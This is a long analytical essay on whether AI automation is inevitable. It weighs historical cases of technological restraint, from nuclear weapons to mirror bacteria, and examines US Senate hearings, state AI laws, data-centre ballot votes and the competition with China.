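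Whether a six-month delay matters depends on how people use the time. Suppose full automation would arrive in January 2030, and a law to support people who lose their jobs takes effect in January 2031. Workers would go without that support for a year, and the delay would cut that to six months. But if legislators start work only after the jobs disappear, and then need a year to pass a law, workers would still go without support for a year, and the delay would only make that year start six months later.

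A delay also postpones the benefits. If automation would save 1,000 lives a month through better medicine, a six-month delay would mean 6,000 more deaths. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described "technodeterminist", gives weight to this harm and cites self-driving cars as a technology that people should not delay. If the firm that withdraws is the most careful of the five, a more reckless one may also finish first.

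The table also shows where the argument fails. Each firm may be right that the other four would continue without it. But suppose all five would prefer to stop, and each continues only because it expects the others to. Then "others will build it" is true for each firm as long as they all believe it, and an agreement they trusted could make it false. Fisher and Severini similarly write that if general AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe it is.

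### Disagreements about history

Part of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed about the engineering. Fisher and Severini identify three questions that separate people who expect AI to transform society from those who doubt it, and argue that science cannot settle any of them.

The first questions are whether a machine can be intelligent at all, and whether people could recognise it if it were. Philosophers such as John Searle have doubted that anything non-biological can really think. The Mechanize argument need not depend much on this question, because an employer who replaces an accountant needs correct accounts and may not care whether the machine understands them.

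The difference in time frame matters more. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his forecast of AI's effects to ten years because he distrusted longer forecasts. Barnett and colleagues draw on thousands of years of history and give no date for full automation. Acemoglu could be right that AI will have modest effects over ten years even if Barnett and colleagues are right about the next hundred.

The remaining question is whether progress will speed up, stay steady or slow down. Fisher and Severini describe progress as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, the unsolved problems that hold up everything that depends on solving them. They cite work suggesting that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years, so keeping the same rate of progress would require doubling the number of researchers over each such period.

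The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long argued about this. Kurzweil expects technology as a whole to keep growing exponentially, while Modis expects growth to follow an S-shaped curve and level off. Early measurements cannot easily show who is right. On the standard S-curve, growth at any moment is

growth rate = *r* × (1 − *y*/*K*)

where *r* is the initial growth rate, *y* is the level reached so far and *K* is the ceiling. When a technology has reached 5% of its ceiling, it is still growing at 95% of the initial rate, so the curve looks almost exponential. At half the ceiling, the rate has halved. In 2005 Modis estimated that internet use would level off at about 72%, but it has since reached about 92% in the United States. The S-curve was a reasonable choice for a percentage, which cannot exceed 100, but he put the ceiling much too low.

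Fisher and Severini go a little too far in treating these questions as ones that evidence cannot help answer. AI's progress in mathematics since they wrote in January 2025 rules out some early limits on its abilities, although it does not show where a later limit might be. Engineers can measure how fast AI is improving, but they need assumptions about history to predict how long the improvement will continue or whether societies could agree to stop it.

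### Whether automation should come sooner

Even if all five premises were true, people would still need a separate reason to hasten automation. Barnett and colleagues argue that automation will bring great wealth and medical cures that could extend billions of lives, and they think these benefits will far outweigh the drawbacks. *Water Above the Ocean* criticizes them for giving this claim only a paragraph and a half and no evidence.

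Its writer also argues that how an outcome comes about matters even when the outcome is inevitable. Britain was too small to keep its empire for ever, so its colonies would all have become independent eventually. But Canada and Australia gained independence gradually and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died in the partition of India. The pace of automation matters too, because moving faster would leave governments less time to prepare.

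Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett himself estimated a one-in-three chance that within 20 years wages would fall below what people need to survive, and a two-in-three chance that this would happen within 100. Low wages need not mean poverty if people can live on investments or government payments, and Mechanize expects the new wealth to be widely shared. Drago doubts it, because many governments that rely on oil revenue have neglected their citizens. Neither view follows from the claim that automation is inevitable.

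Mechanize has a commercial interest in the argument. Its essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago has one too, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building the personal AI models he recommends. These interests are a reason to check what each side leaves out, but they do not make either side's premises false.

Drago also suggests that people who really believed in inevitability would not need to recruit anyone. That objection is weak, because Barnett and colleagues say only that the outcome is fixed. Hiring people to make it happen sooner, or to profit from it before competitors do, is consistent with that claim.

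## Technologies that were delayed, restricted or abandoned

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has found about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint, meaning decisions to delay, limit or forgo a technology that people could develop. If competition forces people to build powerful technologies, history should contain few that people could have built and had good reason to build, but gave up.

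### What a list of 160 cases can show

Maas compiled the list while working on AI strategy with a research group at the University of Cambridge. It includes cases where a country or company chose restraint alone, where several agreed on it, and where outsiders imposed it. He called it a preliminary longlist and said many cases needed much more analysis. He also rated how strong the restraint was and how well each case would carry over to AGI, and described these ratings as subjective.

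The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons that would have spread radioactive dust. A Soviet committee stopped work on OGAS, an early national computer network. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) discusses some of these cases.

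Maas thinks people underestimate how often technologies are delayed, restricted or abandoned. They remember the weapons that exist and the treaties that failed, but cancelled projects get little attention. They may also assume that anything a government cancelled could never have worked. He concludes that the record of restraint, though imperfect, is better than one would expect from rational self-interest.

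The list cannot show how common restraint is, because it leaves out the technologies that people did build. Some entries are also doubtful. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it rather than because anyone had decided against it. Project West Ford, an American plan to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit, was carried out in 1963. It worked, but communications satellites soon did the job better. A few well-documented cases are more informative than the number of entries.

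### Nuclear weapons

In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, John F. Kennedy was asked whether he still hoped for a nuclear test ban treaty. He said he was "haunted by the feeling" that the four nuclear powers might become ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were about seven by 1975, as China had tested a bomb in 1964 and India in 1974, and Israel had almost certainly built one in secret. Pakistan and North Korea followed, bringing the total to the nine listed in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

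Maas writes that many of the technologies on his list seemed inevitable at the time. Kennedy's forecast was more careful, because it applied only "unless we are successful". He was warning of an outcome he wanted to prevent, and he used the forecast to argue for the treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed that August.

The incentive to build was strong, since a small country with a bomb can deter a much larger one. Maas counts about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. If each belonged to a different country, the nine current nuclear states make up between 24% and 29% of the countries that undertook or considered one. Some of the others probably never got past committee discussions. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990.

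Most countries that chose not to build nuclear weapons had a substitute for them. The Thai news site Bangkokbiznews (2026) recounts that American allies relied on the United States to deter attacks and so believed they did not need their own. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their nuclear weapons programmes, and they depended on it too heavily to refuse. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 added a promise by other states not to acquire nuclear weapons, with inspections to check compliance.

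Barnett and colleagues could say this fits their theory, because they accept that people give up technologies that have good substitutes. But governments negotiated this substitute rather than discovering it, and they had to keep it believable for decades.

Bangkokbiznews reports that allies' trust in American protection is fading, and SIPRI reports that Germany and other European states want to share in French and British nuclear arrangements as well. Finland and Sweden, once nonaligned supporters of disarmament, have changed their nuclear policies drastically, a SIPRI researcher told DW. In May 2026, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

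Attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities may also have weakened the treaty. After them, a senior Iranian member of parliament called leaving it a "serious national demand", according to the state broadcaster Press TV (*NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026). *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) argues that states that could build a bomb fairly quickly but have not are becoming more important. Such a state is still exercising restraint, though it could stop at short notice. Most countries have shown restraint for nearly 60 years, but this has limited only which countries own nuclear weapons, and the nine that do have an estimated 12,187 warheads between them.

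### Human cloning and edited embryos

Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. In his 1997 book *Remaking Eden*, the Princeton biologist Lee Silver argued that the global market would bring cloning and the genetic selection of children regardless of what governments wanted.

Governments acted quickly against human cloning. Nineteen European countries signed a protocol against it in January 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. The United States never passed a federal ban. A company called Clonaid announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but produced no proof, and about 30 years after Dolly the sheep, there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human.

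Low success rates, as well as laws, held back human cloning. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. In 2018, Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by the same basic method. Using the cells that worked best, they had placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies. At that rate, human cloning would put women through many failed pregnancies. Demand was also weak, because infertile couples can use IVF and donated eggs or sperm.

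Editing an embryo's genes is easier, and the changes can pass to all its descendants. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the girls to the risk of unintended changes to their DNA for little benefit.

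A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019. A third edited child had been born by then. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed the policies of 96 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none expressly allowed it.

One scientist had therefore been able to break the rule, but he did not inspire many imitators. Researchers condemned him, and a clinic offering embryo editing would have had few customers, since most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can have their IVF embryos screened instead. Screening would be a weaker substitute if editing could safely make children healthier or cleverer than screening can. Investors have started to bet on the health benefits. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether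 embryo editing could prevent disease safely.

### Supersonic airliners

In the 1960s, much of the aviation industry expected supersonic airliners to take over long-distance travel. Boeing put the cockpit of its 747 above the main deck partly so that airlines could load freight through the nose once passengers had moved to faster aircraft. President Kennedy started an American supersonic programme in June 1963, after Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde. By the end of the decade, 26 airlines had reserved 122 of the supersonic aircraft Boeing was designing.

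An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the US government tested public tolerance of the noise by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for about six months. By the end, about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with it. Opponents of a planned US supersonic airliner also objected to its cost and to possible damage to the ozone layer. Congress stopped funding the airliner in March 1971, after spending roughly $1 billion, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land.

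Concorde went into service in 1976. It crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, half the usual time, but it carried only about 100 passengers and burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a 747. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, bought it. They flew 14 aircraft until 2003.

The US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land lasted more than 50 years. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it and set noise limits instead. That January, the company Boom Supersonic had flown a small test aircraft at high altitude and only slightly above the speed of sound, which kept an audible boom from reaching the ground. An airliner flying this way over land would save passengers less time than Concorde did over the ocean.

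### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one form of each. All known life, for example, has right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made yet, would have the opposite form of every such molecule.

In December 2024 the journal *Science* published a warning against trying to create mirror bacteria. The warning came from 38 scientists, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, and led to the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Antibiotics might not work on a mirror bacterium, and neither might immune defences, which evolved against ordinary microbes. The viruses and other microbes that keep bacteria in check might not recognise it either, so it could spread through people, crops and wildlife with little to stop it.

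*How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that many scientists believe people will eventually know how to make mirror organisms, and that some of them want to ban or heavily restrict the research. Some of those who gave the warning therefore agree with determinists that the technology is feasible, but think people can still refuse to build it. Kate Adamala, one of the 38 people who gave the warning, had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave it up.

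The refusal to create mirror organisms has held so far. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be working on one, although the European Union, the United States and China had funded projects, some as recently as 2019. According to Ecoticias, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, and the funders Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not pay for the creation of mirror organisms.

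None of this binds scientists who have other funding. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist who co-wrote the warning, told the American Association of Immunologists that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed" (AAI, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed a code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders as a first step toward stronger government action.

The restraint is only two years old, and researchers have given up very little for it. Ireland gives an expert estimate of another 10 to 30 years before anyone could make a mirror organism. Mirror molecules, the profitable part of the field, may make longer-lasting drugs, and chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. But research on these molecules also makes the organism easier to build. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that laboratories had already made several of the basic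 parts, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. The board expected further progress to make the work cheaper and open it to more people.

A ban would be easier to enforce if inspectors could recognise a mirror microbe. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a possible way to detect mirror life, but detection may come too late if the organism has already been released.

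### Telling choice from cost

A sceptic can object that most of these technologies were unattractive anyway. On this view, Congress cancelled a bad aeroplane and parents never wanted clones, so these cases don't show that people can give up something they have strong reasons to want.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* counts a technology as a resisted temptation only if someone had a large incentive to pursue it and held back because of ethical concerns or harm to other people. AI Impacts has investigated three such cases, including vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It estimates that refusing to use these trials for COVID-19 vaccines cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and led to 100,000 to a million deaths. These figures depend heavily on how much sooner vaccines would have arrived, but even a tenth of the lower estimates would be a strong incentive. AI Impacts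 lists the genetic engineering of humans as a plausible case but has not investigated it.

The test is too strict for some purposes. A country that gives up nuclear weapons in return for an ally's protection has made a choice, but it may fail the test because it is acting in its own interest. To tell whether choice or cost held a technology back, it is more useful to ask what the builder could already do, whether people not bound by the rule went ahead, and what happened when the rule or the cost changed.

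South Africa's bombs existed, so poor performance cannot explain why it dismantled them. For Concorde, cost was probably a larger obstacle than the American ban. The ban closed routes across the United States and so left fewer sales to pay for development, but it did not apply over the Atlantic, and no private airline bought the aircraft even for that route. As the ban is lifted, airlines' decisions will be able to test this explanation. Scientists refuse to make mirror bacteria but also do not know how, so nobody can yet tell which is stopping them.

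The early electric car is the disputed example. In Maas's account, electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and then declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. But the wish to go touring counted against electric cars only because their batteries were poor. A kilogram of petrol holds about 12,000 watt-hours of energy, while a kilogram of lead-acid battery then held about 25. Suppose an early engine wasted 85% of its fuel's energy and an electric car wasted nothing. The petrol car still had

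12,000 × 0.15 ÷ 25 = 72

times as much useful energy for each kilogram it carried. Electric cars returned in large numbers only after lithium-ion batteries had improved greatly.

Batteries were only one reason early electric cars did not become widespread. Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen estimated in 2021 that most American car models might have been electric if power grids had spread 15 or 20 years earlier. How much range mattered also depended on what people wanted a car for, and more buyers might have paid for better batteries. The electric car is therefore a fair example of how a technology's form depends on circumstances, but it doesn't illustrate restraint well, because nobody decided to do without it and no rule stopped anyone from making one.

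### Whether older societies count

Maas's list also includes examples from before modern industry. English investors, for example, avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. In *No True Scotland*, Maas argues for admitting such evidence unless there is a good reason to exclude it.

Maas disputes the common argument that only societies on the way to the Industrial Revolution can teach modern ones anything, because historians still disagree about what caused it. If the cause was easily mined coal, few earlier technologies mattered apart from mining. If it was the exchange of ideas, the printing press mattered most. Without an agreed cause, nobody can say which societies were on the way to it. He adds that slower change can help historians, who can see the effects of one invention before the next arrives.

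The main reply is Heilbroner's point that capitalism puts economic pressure on inventors. The sawmill case suggests why that pressure matters. Dutch mills had cut timber by wind power since the 1590s, but England could buy planks from abroad, so it could get by despite the mistake about the law. A modern firm whose rivals used a cheaper method would soon ask a lawyer to check the law.

Both arguments are partly right. Older societies are good evidence that people can live with very different sets of tools, but we can learn little from them about how long anyone can refuse a tool that makes rivals stronger. Nuclear weapons are better evidence on that question, because most countries have gone without them through decades of intense military competition.

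### Conditions that helped, and whether AI meets them

Restraint was easiest where people could get most of what they wanted in another way. This is true of some AI tasks. A hospital, for example, may need a program that reads scans but not a general agent. It is much less true of the whole economy if Barnett and colleagues are right about the advantage of replacing workers.

In *Paths Untaken*, Maas names other features that seem to have helped countries or companies hold back on their own: the technology took a long time to build, with an uncertain reward and nothing to sell along the way; a single institution controlled it; or the public disliked it. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released, he judged these features absent or weaker in AI. Since then, AI companies have earned enough from each generation of models to help pay for the next, so the first feature is now clearly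 missing. No single institution controls AI either, since several companies and at least two countries compete at the front of the field. Some of the public is uneasy about AI, but many of those people use it.

Violations of a restriction on AI would be easier to detect than violations of a rule against mirror bacteria, which might have to cover small laboratories. Large data centres are about as hard to hide as a uranium enrichment plant. This makes an agreement to restrict new frontier models more practical than the failed bans on printing and encryption.

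Researchers agree less about the dangers of advanced AI than about those of mirror cells. Biologists who had wanted to build mirror cells mostly agreed, after reading the evidence, that the cells would be dangerous, and a mirror epidemic would threaten its maker along with everyone else. AI researchers still disagree about whether advanced AI could escape control, and those who call for a pause have not persuaded the companies that would have to stop.

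In all four cases, people kept a useful activity closely related to the one they gave up. Countries without nuclear weapons run nuclear power stations, clinics offer IVF but do not implant edited embryos, airlines could fly supersonic over the sea, and chemists make mirror molecules. An inspector or a court can usually tell the permitted activity from the prohibited one. The distinction is less clear for AI, because one model can write ordinary software and also find ways to break into it. Governments could limit the computing power used to train a model, but as methods improve, developers can get the same abilities with less computing power, so a fixed limit would gradually stop fewer of the models it was meant to stop.

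## Claims in US lawmaking that AI cannot be stopped

Many leading AI companies are American, so the US Congress could do more than most legislatures to restrict AI. In 2023, several senators said that nobody could stop it.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach analysed six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held between May 2023 and September 2024, with 15 hours of testimony on subjects from licensing to election deepfakes. She sorted passages by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies serve the nation's values by building it.

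### Who testified

Leach writes in one place that 21 witnesses testified, but in another that the technology industry supplied ten of sixteen participants. Her appendix lists 21 and labels eight of them, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, only as technology industry. Three more, such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, have an industry label alongside another one, and two are former insiders. The industry's share of the 21 is therefore 38% if only the first eight count, 52% with the next three, and 62% with the former insiders as well.

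The highest figure is about ten of sixteen, but it includes Helen Toner and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and become its critics. Leach's statement that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the industry is too strong for the whole series. It fits the first three hearings better, since seven of their nine witnesses had a current industry label. All the statements about inevitability she quotes come from those hearings.

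### What witnesses and senators said

On 12 September 2023 William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the subcommittee that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker had already said "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle" on 16 May, according to the U.S. Senate's transcript, though Leach quotes him after Dally, as if the senator had picked up the industry's phrase. Booker was asking how to regulate AI and wanted advice on setting up an agency. Gary Marcus, a professor and critic of the industry, answered that there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles", such as machines that could improve themselves.

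Later in the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked about a recent open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Altman was not sure what companies would do after the six months, and Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that a pause was practical. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, then said, "The world won't wait," and Booker said, "Nobody's pausing." Marcus had signed the letter, but he agreed with Booker that a pause was unrealistic.

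The senators spoke after the companies on this point, but that does not show where they got the idea. Before Hawley mentioned the letter, Booker had already said there was no way to stop AI. Booker and Blumenthal also referred to private conversations with Altman, which no transcript covers. The belief was clearly present at the hearing, where CBS News reported a consensus that AI would keep advancing quickly.

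At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in July, Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI development to a gold rush. Leach takes him to mean that Congress would not pass laws to slow AI or meaningfully shape it. The hearing transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), gives little support to this reading. Blumenthal had opened the hearing by proposing licences for companies that develop high-risk AI and a new body to enforce the rules, and he complained that the gold rush had too few law enforcers.

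By September Blumenthal and Hawley had drawn up a framework for legislation, with licences, independent oversight and liability for harm. "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," Blumenthal said at the hearing where Dally testified (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2025). He hoped for a law by the end of 2023, but three years later Congress has not passed one.

Leach appears to have coded the hearings alone, without a second reader who might have questioned her interpretation of Blumenthal. She illustrates each theme with quotations but does not count how often people expressed it or disagreed with it. She also does not compare these hearings with hearings on other technologies, so her study cannot show whether senators are more fatalistic about AI than they were about social media or cloning.

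Her claim that AI models copy instead of learning is hard to reconcile with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude and the Lean community certified in November 2026. Her concern about who gets to describe AI to Congress does not depend on that claim, and it matters more if the technology is powerful.

### From "it will come" to "it cannot be limited"

Dally made the clearest case for moving from the first claim to the second. He argued that developers have published their methods, anyone can send software abroad at the press of a button, and no country controls a step in production that everyone else depends on. If all this is true, one country's restrictions will not keep AI from spreading. Dally still accepted that high-risk uses might need licences.

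His first two points are right about existing software, because nobody can recall an algorithm that thousands of people have copied, but they are much weaker for models that nobody has trained yet. A company that runs a new model on its own computers can also change it or cut off a user, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explained at the July hearing.

The point about chokepoints was doubtful even then. Seven weeks before Dally testified, Amodei told the subcommittee that AI production has bottlenecks, including chips and the equipment for making them, and that a very large fraction of the chips depend on Taiwan. Nvidia designs most of the chips AI companies use. The US government had restricted Nvidia's sales to China since October 2022, which gave the company a commercial reason to argue that such controls would not work.

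Even when nobody can stop a technology, governments can limit it. Booker compared AI to the car. Cars spread everywhere, and several federal agencies now regulate them. Marcus suggested that a company might release a system to a million or ten million people, but would need an outside review before releasing it to 100 million. A rule like that would affect the form AI takes without preventing anyone from building it.

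Some of the senators' forecasts were partly about their own choices. Booker said a pause would not happen because there was no body to enforce one. He could not create such a body for the whole world, but as one of a hundred senators, he could vote to create one for the United States. Senator Peter Welch also thought Congress could not keep up with the technology, and he concluded that it should set up an agency that could.

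### State laws, and the attempts to block them

Booker and Blumenthal have been right about a pause, since no US law has required one. But several states have passed rules for AI developers, despite repeated federal attempts to block them.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes another Republican attempt that November, which also failed. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

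In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal rules could override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC argues that the administration has no power to override state laws by itself.

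Colorado retreated from its 2024 act, which would have made companies guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide, for example, whom to hire. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that it removed many of the safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed, but the state had already postponed the original act, and the governor had expressed doubts when he signed that act.

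Three other states went ahead with laws for the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and give them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028.

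These laws govern what developers disclose and how they check for danger. They do not cap the computing power used to train a model, and developers need neither a licence to train one nor a regulator's approval to release it. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

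The fines are small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which a company with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in in less than 20 minutes. The duty to publish a written plan may have more effect than the fines, because a customer, a journalist or a court can compare the plan with the company's conduct.

Congress may still override some state AI laws. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The leading House bill comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). The later bill would bar states from placing new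 obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan proposed letting state laws stand if they are stricter than the federal one. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard is now possible. Both sides in this dispute evidently believe laws can affect how companies develop AI, since otherwise they would have little reason to care which laws pass.

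### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, and won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

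Most opponents were not trying to stop AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists concerns about electricity costs and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger about utility bills and pollution. A voter could use a chatbot every day and still oppose a nearby data center. The measures reached the ballot where opposition was already strong, so the result does not mean that 98% of American towns would vote the same way.

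The measures restrict buildings but not AI models. A company that is refused in one town can apply in another or build abroad. But Dally's description of software crossing the world at the press of a button leaves out the buildings AI runs in, which need land, power lines and planning permission. If enough towns refuse, companies will have to pay more for sites or wait longer for them.

State governments may add to the pressure. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for them, and the exemption is projected to cost $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). These are campaign positions so far, and a state that depends on the industry for investment may settle for charging it more.

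### The race with China

Leach finds it contradictory that industry witnesses called AI inevitable but also warned that heavy regulation could hold it back. Both claims can be true if someone will build the technology anyway and American rules affect only whether it happens in the United States. Altman warned in May 2023 that Congress might slow American companies enough for "China or somebody else" to progress faster.

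This argument is harder to answer than Dally's because it doesn't depend on technology having a logic of its own. It relies on competition between states. Congress can regulate every American company but has no authority over China, and Allan Dafoe thinks such competition forces states to adopt powerful technologies.

How much the argument proves depends on how far a rule would slow American companies. Suppose they are six months ahead of their Chinese rivals, a rule cuts their speed by a fraction *s*, and the Chinese companies continue at the old pace. The lead would then last

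6 ÷ *s* months

A complete halt (*s* = 1) would use up the lead in six months, while a rule that slowed American companies by 5% would take ten years. The race with China is therefore a serious objection to a long pause by the United States alone, but a weak one to audits or incident reports. The lead might also last longer than the formula implies, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy.

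The argument also assumes that China will not slow down. At the July 2023 hearing, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had just visited China, said that Americans had slightly overstated the threat. He thought Chinese companies were mostly building inferior copies of American systems, but he also reported that China openly aimed to lead the world in AI and was probably investing more public money in it than the United States. His assessment of the companies became less reassuring in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model.

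China has nevertheless regulated AI while trying to win the AI race. Its national rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public took effect in August 2023 and require security assessments for many services. Rijul Gupta, the head of the deepfake-detection company Deep Media, warned senators against adopting regulations like China's. Senators therefore heard China described both as a rival that would not wait and as an example of too much regulation.

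Chinese courts and officials have since gone further. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court on who pays when AI causes harm. Providers of generative AI programs are liable only if they were at fault, while the standard for robots is stricter. According to official commentary, developers and providers should take more care as their systems become more autonomous. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

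These measures are good evidence that a government can regulate AI without giving up the race, but they do not show that China would accept a slower pace. Some of China's rules are meant to help its industry. *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, presents standards for particular industries as a way to spread AI through the economy. A country that writes the standards can also make its own companies' products easier to sell abroad. China's proposals include a guideline on the risks of generative AI, developed with other countries, so its work on standards can serve both safety and competition.

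The export controls that China proposed on 16 October 2026 are just as ambiguous. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The Chinese government clearly sees AI as a strategic asset, as the race argument assumes, but it also thinks it can control where the technology goes, which Dally said no nation could do. The draft exempts anything already public through papers or open-source releases, so Chinese officials seem to agree with him that nobody can take back what developers have published. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

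President Trump's position changed over the autumn. On 14 September he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

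The early November remark is a much weaker claim than Booker's "Nobody's pausing". A president who accepts guardrails as long as they impose little burden accepts that the government can impose them, so the dispute is about how much of a burden they would be. But Chinese officials can read the later remark as evidence that the United States will not slow down, and so as a reason to keep going, just as Blumenthal saw America's adversaries as a reason to keep going. At the July 2023 hearing, Bengio had recommended first agreeing with China on basic safety rules, because a computer virus or an engineered disease would cross borders whichever country was ahead in AI.

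## Attempts to slow or redirect AI development

The open letter that senators discussed in May 2023 was the first widely noticed attempt to slow AI development. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had published it that March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

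No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but the company did not agree to wait for any fixed period. Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, in the same month that he signed the open letter calling for a pause.

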